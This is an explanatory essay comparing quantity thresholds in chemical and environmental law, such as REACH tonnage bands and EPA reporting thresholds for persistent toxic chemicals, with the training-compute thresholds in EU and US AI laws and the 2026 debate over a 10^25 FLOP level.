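# Quantity thresholds in chemical and environmental law as precedents for AI compute thresholds

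## What quantity thresholds do, and where AI law uses them

A quantity threshold is an amount above which a legal duty begins. Chemical and environmental laws use many of them. A company that makes a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Union's chemicals agency. An American factory that processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed toxic chemical in a year must report how much of it escapes. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the EU have written rules of the same form for artificial intelligence, in which the amount is the computation a developer uses to train a model.

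Lawmakers care about people breathing a solvent, or about what a model might help somebody do, and rarely about the amount itself. Exposure and abilities are slow and expensive to measure, and a regulator needs to know whom to ask before anyone has measured them. So the law uses a proxy that is easier to measure, such as tonnes for exposure or computation for a model's abilities. Even *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of the idea, calls computation a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for large-scale harm.

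### The parts of a threshold

A threshold has five working parts, and two laws that share a number can still differ a good deal in the other four.

A threshold's unit is what regulators count and the period over which they count it. REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, uses tonnes per year. The AI laws use arithmetic operations over a model's whole training, with no fixed period. If its sales fall, a chemical company can drop into a lower band the next year, whereas a model's total can only rise.

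The level is the number itself: one tonne, 25,000 pounds, 10^25 operations. The next section explains how the drafters of REACH arrived at theirs.

The counting rule determines which amounts are added together. REACH adds up one substance for one manufacturer or importer. For AI, *Recital 111* in the preamble to the EU's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). American state laws name the original training run and later modifications, but not synthetic data, so a developer that generates a lot of it might reach an EU threshold sooner than an American one set at the same number. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run. They note that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and at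 most about 14% in the language-model cases they knew of. They were writing in 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the fraction is probably larger now.

The duty is what a firm must do once it crosses the threshold, which can range from filing a form to carrying out years of animal testing. Laws also differ in whether crossing the threshold conclusively brings a firm within a definition or only creates a presumption that the firm can argue against.

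Finally, AI laws differ in who can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself, for example, while a California state department can only recommend a change to the legislature.

### Catching too much and missing too much

Because the amount is a proxy for harm, a threshold set at any level will catch some harmless cases (over-inclusion) or miss some harmful ones (under-inclusion).

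Suppose ten substances are on sale in a country. Three are harmful, and firms make them in yearly amounts of 2, 40 and 300 tonnes. The other seven are harmless and are made in yearly amounts of 1, 3, 5, 20, 60, 150 and 900 tonnes. A threshold of 10 tonnes covers two of the harmful substances and four of the harmless ones. Raising it to 100 tonnes reduces the number of harmless substances covered to two, but leaves out two harmful ones. Lowering it to 2 tonnes covers all three harmful substances, but also six of the seven harmless ones. No threshold avoids both errors, because amount and harm are only loosely related in this example. If the three harmful substances were also the three made in the largest amounts, a single threshold could separate them from the harmless ones.

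How much the errors matter depends on the duty. If crossing the line means sending in a form, six needless forms are a small burden to accept for catching the dangerous 2-tonne substance, but if it means a long programme of toxicity studies, the same six cases are a serious waste. This is why Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work as an initial filter, used to identify which models a regulator should look at and to make their developers study the risks. More precise tests, such as evaluations of what a model can do, would then determine which safety measures the developer must take. A rather poor proxy is acceptable as an initial filter, but much harder to accept as the basis for final obligations.

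### Four regimes that recur

REACH makes companies responsible for showing that the chemicals they sell are safe. A firm that makes or imports a substance registers it with the European Chemicals Agency and must supply more data in higher tonnage bands, which start at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. In the lowest band, the firm supplies fairly basic information. From 10 tonnes, it must also assess the substance's safety, and the top bands require long-term studies.

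The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register, in 1986, two years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. It covers facilities in certain industries that have at least ten full-time employees. A covered facility must report its releases and waste for each listed chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of that chemical a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds a year in some other way. The TRI requires disclosure but does not limit releases, which makes it the closest of the chemical regimes to the American state AI laws.

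The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a US law of 1976, uses a quantity threshold to relax a requirement rather than to trigger one. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it makes a new chemical in any commercial amount, but if it will make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year, it can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a shorter review.

Air-pollution rules apply to plants, while the chemical laws mostly apply to substances. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant generally counts as a "major source" and needs an operating permit if it has the potential to emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Potential to emit means the most the plant could release at full capacity within legally enforceable limits. The EU's emissions trading system, running since 2005, covers combustion plants with more than 20 megawatts of thermal input, and their operators must surrender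 an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide. Coverage under the EU system depends on the size of the equipment, even though the number of allowances owed depends on emissions.

### FLOP and training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with hardware speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the speedometer reading.

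Heim and Koessler use Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. The A100, now an old model, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so one running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, roughly a thousand A100s would take a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would take a year to reach 10^26. A thousand would pass 10^23 in under four days. Real training runs never sustain the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.

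No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little for now. The compute behind leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, so a twofold difference between measurement methods equals about half a year of progress. At the same pace, going from 10^25 to 10^26 takes about 20 months. That is precise enough for a regulator who wants to know roughly which models are at the frontier, but less reassuring for a company whose model is at 0.8 or 1.2 times the limit, since the choice of method could decide which side of the threshold it falls on.

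Developers can estimate compute before training starts, unlike most measures of an AI model. A regulator relying on test results or user numbers would have to wait until the model existed. Several laws depend on this early estimate. California's law covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power to cross its threshold, and the EU requires notification once a provider knows that a model will cross the EU threshold.

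### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, which began as a set of rules about uses of AI, regardless of the underlying technology. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, traces the Act's compute thresholds to the arrival of ChatGPT during the negotiations. Among the American states, California's legislature passed that state's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Three states have since enacted laws.

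| Measure | Level (operations) | What crossing it starts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Indication of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | In use; not legally binding |
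| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security of the model's weights, share safety-test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 15 days; published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
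| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 | Published framework and incident reports for large developers; outside verification for the largest | Not law |

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore subject to the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but to none under the three state laws.

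Under the EU's AI Act, a model above the 10^25 compute threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which is the Act's underlying test, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a provider can contest this presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model, despite its compute, does not match the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision, and if not, they continue.

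The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. On paper, this power covers dangerous models below the threshold, while rebuttal lets harmless ones above it avoid designation. Providers have reason to take the procedure seriously because the Commission can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* when the enforcement powers began. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

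The EU's lower figure, 10^23, helps determine which models count as "general-purpose". The AI Act places documentation and copyright duties on providers of such models without saying how general a model must be, so the Commission's guidelines use compute as an indicator. The figure corresponds to the compute developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. An earlier draft set it at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. A model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. Because the figure is only an indicator, a model above it that only transcribes speech is still excluded, while a model below it may be included if it handles a wide range of tasks.

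American legislators put the threshold in a definition. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute's text, which defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same number and nearly the same wording. Including integer operations closes a gap in the EU text, where Article 51 counts only floating-point operations and a developer could in principle do part of its training in uncounted integer arithmetic. None of the three state laws lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, or lets an official designate one below it. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with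 more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that addressing this might require another law.

The near-identical wording is deliberate. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought New York's act closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, signed that July, as modelled largely on the other two.

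Members of Congress have proposed similar rules, none of which is law. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act has frontier provisions that closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That effort led to *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that also sets the threshold at 10^26. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and officials could adjust the threshold by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also set up a federal regulator for frontier AI.

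### What AI policy has borrowed from other fields

The record suggests that AI lawmakers did not take the idea of a quantity threshold from chemical law, although the rules look alike. The AI Act's preamble justifies its threshold by describing compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. California's findings credit a state working group on frontier AI and cite no other field of regulation. Heim and Koessler, like the George Washington article, argue mainly from the properties of compute itself, namely that it tracks capabilities, that developers can estimate it early, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it.

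The most deliberate borrowing concerns limits on the probability of harm, rather than on quantity. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) draw on nuclear, aviation, maritime and space regulation to ask how much risk from an AI system is too much. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits determine whether an activity may go ahead, whereas a tonnage band only determines who has to supply data for a later decision.

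Koessler and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. They use compute thresholds only to identify models for further scrutiny, not as criteria for acceptable risk. Tonnage thresholds serve much the same purpose at the entry to REACH. Chemical regulators have decades of experience setting such thresholds and dealing with the consequences, while the oldest compute threshold dates from 2023.

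## How Europe chose its chemical tonnage bands

The tonnage bands in REACH replaced an older set of thresholds that started much lower. Under the earlier rules, a company that wanted to sell a new chemical in the EU had to test it before selling more than 10 kilograms a year. It had to test further at 100 kilograms, and again at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tests at the lower steps mostly covered acute hazards, meaning harm that appears soon after a short exposure. At the higher steps, the company paid for longer and more expensive studies of repeated exposure, reproduction and cancer.

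Older chemicals were exempt from all of this. Anything on the market in September 1981 counted as an "existing" substance, and the official inventory had 100,106 entries. Twenty years later there were only about 2,700 "new" substances. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that proposed REACH, existing substances still made up more than 99% of the volume on sale.

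Authorities could demand tests on an existing substance only after proving that it might present a serious risk, which was almost impossible without test results. They chose about 140 substances for full assessment and finished only a small number. Companies also did not always know which rules applied to them. When inspectors checked 1,400 substances at 178 companies, the companies could not say whether about 30% of the substances were new or existing.

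So a firm could sell thousands of tonnes of a 1970s solvent without testing it, while a competitor with a possibly safer replacement had to start testing at 10 kilograms. The 10-kilogram threshold was very strict, but it applied to less than 1% of chemical volume.

### Why the entry level rose a hundredfold

The European Commission proposed to put old and new substances under one set of rules, with higher thresholds to make the system manageable. Companies would register every substance they made or imported in amounts above 1 tonne a year. The threshold for the "base set", a standard package of tests, would rise from 1 tonne to 10. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, companies would supply basic data and generally use only in vitro methods (tests on cells or tissue in a dish). The thresholds for the two larger packages, called Level 1 and Level 2, would stay at 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

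Europe chose its bands partly because of the authorities' workload. Under the old system, authorities checked every dossier on a new substance above 1 tonne, which used a lot of their resources and covered only a small part of the market. The Commission expected the new system to cover about 30,000 substances above 1 tonne, roughly eleven times the number of new substances under the old one. It planned spot checks and computer screening for most of them. Authorities would reserve detailed evaluation for the roughly 5,000 substances above 100 tonnes, plus any lower-volume substances that raised concerns.

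The Commission also thought the old notification rules had held back innovation, including the development of safer chemicals. Besides raising the main threshold, it proposed raising a separate allowance for research from 100 kilograms to 1 tonne and extending it from one year to three. Higher thresholds would also mean fewer tests on animals. For substances with small sales, the Commission argued that extensive testing "is not compensated by the income from sales".

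These are all reasons to avoid the cost of testing. None of them shows that a chemical is safe at 900 kilograms a year, and the Commission had some evidence to the contrary, since testing had found about 70% of new substances to be dangerous. ("Dangerous" is a broad category that includes chemicals that cause allergies as well as those that cause cancer.) A small volume usually limits how many people come into contact with a substance, but the Commission treated tonnage as only a rough guide to exposure. It wanted authorities to be able to waive tests for chemicals that stay inside closed industrial processes, and to ask for more tests where exposure was unusually high.

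The White Paper contains no calculation for choosing 1 tonne over 500 kilograms or 2 tonnes. The old system already had a step at each power of ten, and the Commission moved some duties to higher steps. It knew roughly how many substances each step would cover and what each package of tests cost, so it could estimate the effects of the move.

### Testing costs per kilogram

The European Commission estimated the cost of the base set at about €85,000 per substance, Level 1 at €250,000 and Level 2 at €325,000. The base set therefore costs a company €85 per kilogram of its first year's sales if it sells 1 tonne a year, and €8.50 per kilogram if it sells 10 tonnes.

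Whether sales of a product can cover that cost depends on its price. A solvent that sells for €2 a kilogram would bring in €2,000 a year at 1 tonne, so the base set would use up more than 42 years of revenue. At 10 tonnes a year, it would use up a little over four. For a specialist dye that sells for €500 a kilogram, about two months' sales would cover the tests even at 1 tonne a year. Tonnage is therefore a rough proxy for a firm's ability to pay as well as for exposure.

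The larger packages cost more in total but less per kilogram. Level 1 costs €2.50 per kilogram at 100 tonnes, and Level 2 costs about 33 cents per kilogram at 1,000 tonnes.

Moving the base set from 1 tonne to 10 tonnes greatly reduced the total cost of testing. The Commission believed that companies sold about 10,000 substances in amounts above 10 tonnes, and another 20,000 between 1 and 10 tonnes. At €85,000 each, base sets for those 20,000 would have cost up to €1.7 billion. The Commission estimated that testing all existing substances under its own plan would cost €2.1 billion over eleven years. It did not show its working, but 10,000 base sets and 5,000 Level 1 programmes would cost exactly that much. Keeping the base set at 1 tonne could therefore have raised the total by as much as four-fifths, less whatever companies saved by using data they already had.

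The Commission's case on benefits was much looser. It cited a German estimate that allergies cost Europe €29 billion a year, and argued that even a slight reduction would outweigh the cost of the policy. Testing would cost about €0.2 billion a year, under 1% of that sum, so this is a reasonable argument for testing chemicals in general. But the Commission didn't estimate how much harm came from the substances in each band, so the argument doesn't help anyone choose between a threshold of 1 tonne and one of 10.

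Two years later, the European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) defended the lighter regime for low tonnages as proportionate. Small and medium-sized firms made up more than 95% of the EU's chemical companies and 30% of production value, and the Commission expected them to benefit most, "without diminishing the protection of health and the environment". The savings for small firms are plausible, but the Commission's passage on proportionality gives no evidence that low-volume chemicals do little harm, which the claim about protection would need.

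### What each band requires

REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), kept the four bands from the White Paper.

| Yearly amount | New substances before REACH | Proposal of 2001 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg to 1 tonne | First tests, mostly for acute hazards; more from 100 kg | No registration | No registration |
| 1 to 10 tonnes | Base set | Basic data, mostly in vitro tests | Annex VII, or only its physical and chemical part for some older substances |
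| 10 to 100 tonnes | More extensive tests | Base set | Annexes VII and VIII; chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Level 1 | Level 1, tailored to the substance | As above, plus testing proposals for Annex IX |
| 1,000 tonnes and up | Level 2 | Level 2, tailored to the substance | As above, plus testing proposals for Annexes IX and X |

The annexes list the information required, and each adds to the one before. Annex VII requires tests for skin irritation, mutations in bacteria and short-term toxicity to water fleas. Annex VIII adds a 28-day animal study and a test on fish. Annex IX adds 90-day studies and studies of effects on the unborn, and Annex X adds fuller studies of reproduction and, in some cases, studies of cancer.

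From 10 tonnes, a company must also write a chemical safety report. The report assesses the substance's hazards and, if the substance is hazardous, estimates the exposure from each use and describes how to control the risk. From this threshold, the law therefore no longer relies on tonnage alone as a proxy for exposure.

In the top two bands, companies send the European Chemicals Agency proposals for long-term studies rather than finished results, and the agency decides which studies should go ahead. This is how REACH carries out the White Paper's idea of tailoring tests to the substance. When a company's output of a registered substance reaches the next band, the company must immediately tell the agency what further information the company needs.

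These duties also depend on hazard. Under the European Parliament and Council's rule for the lowest band, a new substance needs the full Annex VII data, while a "phase-in" substance (broadly, one from the old inventory) may need only physical and chemical data, such as its melting point and flammability. However, a phase-in substance needs the full data if it meets either of two criteria in Annex III. The first covers substances that, according to computer models or other evidence, are likely to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or to persist and build up in living things. The second covers substances that are probably hazardous in some other way and have widespread uses, particularly in consumer products. Under the old system, authorities needed proof of a serious risk before they could demand tests, whereas a prediction is enough under Annex III. Annex III still applies only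 from 1 tonne.

A company needs authorisation for each use of certain substances of very high concern, such as carcinogens, however little it sells. The European Commission estimated in 2001 that about 1,400 substances would need authorisation, including some 500 that only future testing would identify. It expected a substantial number to be identified by Level 1 and Level 2 tests, when companies were already using them in large amounts. Because testing requirements depend on volume, a carcinogen that nobody makes in quantities above 10 tonnes is much less likely to reach the list of substances that need authorisation.

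### How lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

The compute thresholds are also powers of ten, but lawmakers had less information when they set them. Neither the EU's AI Act nor President Biden's executive order contains a calculation of its threshold, an estimate of how many models it would cover, or an estimate of what the duties would cost. The thresholds make most sense when compared with the models of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The American threshold of October 2023 was five times that, so it probably covered no existing model. In December 2023, the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of half GPT-4's compute.

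The most likely explanation for the tenfold gap is that the American order was meant to give the government notice of the next generation of models, while the EU wanted its duties to apply to the best existing ones.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives the reasoning for setting a threshold relative to current models. It was written a month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly questioned compute thresholds in 2024. The proposal was to set a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected for GPT-5, test every model above it for dangerous capabilities, and raise it if the tests found nothing. This looked practical because models arrived in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly similar abilities and used similar amounts of compute. If a threshold falls in the gap between two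 waves, its exact value hardly matters, so a round number works as well as any other.

The drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, tried to keep their threshold from going out of date. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes a version that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that developers could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained above that level. The drafters included the second part because training methods improve, so later models need less compute to reach the same performance. It would have been awkward to apply, because a developer in 2026 would have to work out how well a largely hypothetical 2024 model would have performed. Transformer called this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge", though one worth accepting. The three state laws now on the books use the compute number alone.

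A tonne of benzene is as toxic today as it was in 2001, so chemical regulators did not have to deal with a threshold whose meaning changes over time. Training with 10^25 operations produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023, but that model is further behind the best ones. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported, leading models would go from GPT-4's compute to 10^27 operations in about 2.8 years, by early 2026.

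The argument about ability to pay carries over better, though not perfectly. Transformer points out that compute tracks cost closely, so a compute threshold puts testing duties on developers who can afford them. The Commission made a similar argument about chemicals with small sales. But selling a tonne of a chemical brings in money, while training a model only costs money. Computation also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches developers with smaller budgets.

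### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal safety bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. He wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

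Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that rules for the most advanced systems would therefore fall on developers of much weaker ones, and that large laboratories could absorb the expense more easily than small firms. As with the base set, a duty that costs every developer the same amount costs a hundred times as much per operation at 10^25 as at 10^27.

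The main reply is that Anthropic's proposed test combines compute with a financial condition. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes the same two-part test. A start-up with a 3 × 10^25 model, $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would not be covered. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, counted five companies that met both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

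*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the financial condition, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration for now. But Sacks did say "eventually", and that part has some force. The compute and dollar figures are fixed while training runs and AI revenues are growing, so more companies will meet both conditions each year.

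Huxiu raises a related problem, that a company that crosses the threshold must take on a safety team, outside evaluations and a reporting system all at once, which favours firms that already have them. REACH deals with this by spreading its duties over four bands. A compute law could do the same, with light reporting at 10^25 FLOP and outside evaluation only at some higher level. That would answer a good part of Sacks's objection while still requiring developers to report the smaller models.

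There is also an argument for leaving the threshold at 10^25 even though the frontier has moved. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to spot new dangers when they first appear should follow the leading models upwards, to somewhere near 10^27 on Sacks's figures. But if the aim is to cover every model that could do catastrophic harm, the distance from the frontier doesn't matter much, and the right number may be going down. Transformer noted this tension in 2024 but didn't resolve it.

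Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, mostly because of the limits on the government's powers rather than the compute figure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators and would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model.

Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent chemical risks. Mowshowitz replied that chemical risks are "ordinary amounts of danger", which a government can weigh against benefits, while some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz's objection also applies to copying the Commission's reasoning about tonnage. The Commission could accept that some dangerous chemicals would go untested below 1 tonne, partly because the disasters it had in mind, such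 as asbestos and DDT, came from chemicals used in very large amounts. Setting a compute threshold in the same way is safe only if catastrophic harm from AI also requires a very large amount of compute.

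## Lower thresholds for more dangerous substances

REACH applies the same four tonnage bands to every substance, and a substance's hazard mainly affects what a company must supply within each band. The Toxics Release Inventory also began with one set of thresholds for more than 300 chemicals of very different toxicity. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started setting separate thresholds for some of them, at least a hundred times lower than the general ones.

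### The original levels and the test for revising them

Congress set the general thresholds by statute, in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Toxic chemical release forms*. For facilities that make or process a listed chemical, the threshold fell from 75,000 pounds in the first reporting year to 50,000 in the second and 25,000 from the third. For facilities that use a listed chemical in some other way, for example as a solvent for cleaning machines, the threshold was 10,000 pounds from the start.

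The thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a facility handles, not the amount it releases. A plant that processes 30,000 pounds of a chemical in sealed equipment must file a form even if almost none escapes, while a workshop that lets 9,000 pounds of solvent evaporate does not have to. Facilities don't need to take new measurements for the form and may use existing data or reasonable estimates.

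EPA may set a different threshold for a chemical, a class of chemicals or a category of facilities, but the new threshold must "obtain reporting on a substantial majority of total releases of the chemical" at facilities subject to the requirements.

Whether a lower threshold is lawful depends on which releases count toward the total. Suppose reporting facilities release 1,000 pounds of a chemical a year, and smaller users below the threshold release another 4,000. In *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999), the rule that first lowered any of the thresholds, EPA counted only releases that were already reported, which here would be the 1,000 pounds. Any lower threshold passes that test, since everyone who reported before still has to report. One commenter wanted EPA to count the other 4,000 pounds too, and to require a new threshold to capture at least two-thirds of the whole.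 A reduction that raised reported releases from 1,000 pounds to 2,500 would then more than double what was reported but still be unlawful, because it would capture only half of the 5,000-pound total.

Other commenters argued that Congress can only have meant EPA to raise thresholds, because a test that every reduction passes would be pointless. EPA replied that "different" covers both higher and lower thresholds. It also pointed out that Congress had written an explicit one-way limit elsewhere in the same section, barring the agency from requiring reports more than once a year. EPA's reading fits the text better, but it leaves the test rather lopsided. The test protects information already on the register when EPA loosens the rules, as it did in 2006, but never requires EPA to look for releases that nobody reports.

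### The 1999 rule

By the late 1990s, the general thresholds were missing some chemicals. For 1997, EPA received only 29 reports on mercury and its compounds and six on PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls, oily liquids once common in electrical transformers). According to EPA's *Fact Sheet on EPCRA Section 313 Rulemaking*, the environmental group Communities for a Better Environment had petitioned the agency in 1996 to lower the thresholds for such chemicals.

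Mercury and PCBs are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals. They last a long time and build up in living tissue, so small releases can add up to large exposures. EPA's main example was PCBs in the Great Lakes. PCBs barely dissolve in water, but they collect in sediment and fish, and people take in most of their dose through food.

The statute already had a test for toxicity, so EPA needed measures only for persistence and bioaccumulation. For persistence it used the half-life, the time in which half of a chemical breaks down. For bioaccumulation it used the ratio of the chemical's concentration in a fish or other aquatic organism to its concentration in the surrounding water. EPA set two thresholds for each measure.

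| Class | Half-life in water, soil or sediment | Bioaccumulation factor | Yearly threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other listed chemicals | No criterion | No criterion | 25,000 pounds made or processed; 10,000 otherwise used | Toluene |
| PBT chemicals | At least 2 months | At least 1,000 | 100 pounds | The pesticides methoxychlor and trifluralin |
| Highly persistent and bioaccumulative | At least 6 months | At least 5,000 | 10 pounds | Mercury, PCBs, chlordane |
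| Dioxins | As above | As above | 0.1 gram | 17 compounds, counted together |

Some industry commenters wanted EPA to use only the stricter criteria, because international agreements on long-lasting pollutants mostly use a half-life of 6 months and a bioaccumulation factor of 5,000. EPA answered that those agreements ban or restrict chemicals, whereas the register only informs people about them. By the same reasoning, a crude compute threshold is tolerable as an initial filter.

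EPA took several more steps to turn these properties into a threshold in pounds, and its reasoning became looser along the way. It first considered hazard alone. It thought any release of the most persistent chemicals mattered, which implied a threshold of zero. But facilities would have struggled to prove that they handled none at all, so EPA used 1 pound as the practical equivalent of zero.

EPA then compared the two classes. After a year, about 1.6% of a chemical with a half-life of 2 months remains, compared with 25% of one with a half-life of 6 months, which is 16 times as much. Fish also accumulate five times as much of a chemical with a bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 as of one with a factor of 1,000. EPA did not multiply these ratios, arguing that the combined exposure depends on soil, water chemistry, diet and many other factors, and that the thresholds apply to amounts handled rather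 than released. It settled on a ratio of ten, which gave thresholds of 1 pound and 10 pounds.

Only then did EPA bring in cost, by comparing those levels with higher ones.

| Thresholds for the two classes | Cost to industry, first year | Each later year | Reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 pounds | $355 million | $193 million | None from any whole industry |
| 10 and 100 pounds | $191 million | $105 million | Many on mercury, though some remain from every industry |
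| 100 and 1,000 pounds | $99 million | $55 million | All on mercury from factory boilers, among others |

EPA chose the middle option. It was willing to save companies money as long as the public still got significant information from a broad range of industries, so it based the choice on coverage rather than on a comparison of costs and benefits. The options are ten times apart because EPA's data on who handled how much were too limited to distinguish a threshold of 35 pounds from one of 50. That is a better reason for choosing a power of ten than any in the White Paper behind REACH.

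### Dioxins and trace concentrations

Dioxins form as unwanted by-products of burning and of some chemical processes, in such tiny amounts that a 10-pound threshold would have produced no reports. EPA chose 0.1 gram, which is about 45,000 times lower. It expected that even a 1-gram threshold would produce no reports from hazardous-waste incinerators, pulp mills or secondary lead smelters. EPA counted the 17 covered compounds by weight, without adjusting for their different potencies.

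The threshold was so low that it could cover traces of dioxins that animals had absorbed from the environment and that remained in their meat and milk. EPA estimated that thousands of facilities, mainly food processors, might have to report pollution that somebody else had released years earlier. It therefore counted only dioxins that a facility makes itself, or that contaminate a chemical because of how it was made.

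EPA also ended an exemption for trace concentrations of PBT chemicals. Since 1988, facilities had generally been able to ignore a listed chemical that made up less than 1% of a mixture, or 0.1% for carcinogens. Keeping this exemption would have undone much of the effect of lowering the threshold. A plant that processes 5 million pounds of a material containing 0.01% of a PBT chemical handles 500 pounds of the chemical, five times the new 100-pound threshold, but under the exemption it would have counted none. EPA had created the exemption because companies knew little about minor ingredients, and because such small amounts would hardly affect whether a facility reached the old threshold of 25,000 pounds. By 1999 companies had better information, and small amounts could be enough to put a facility over 100 pounds.

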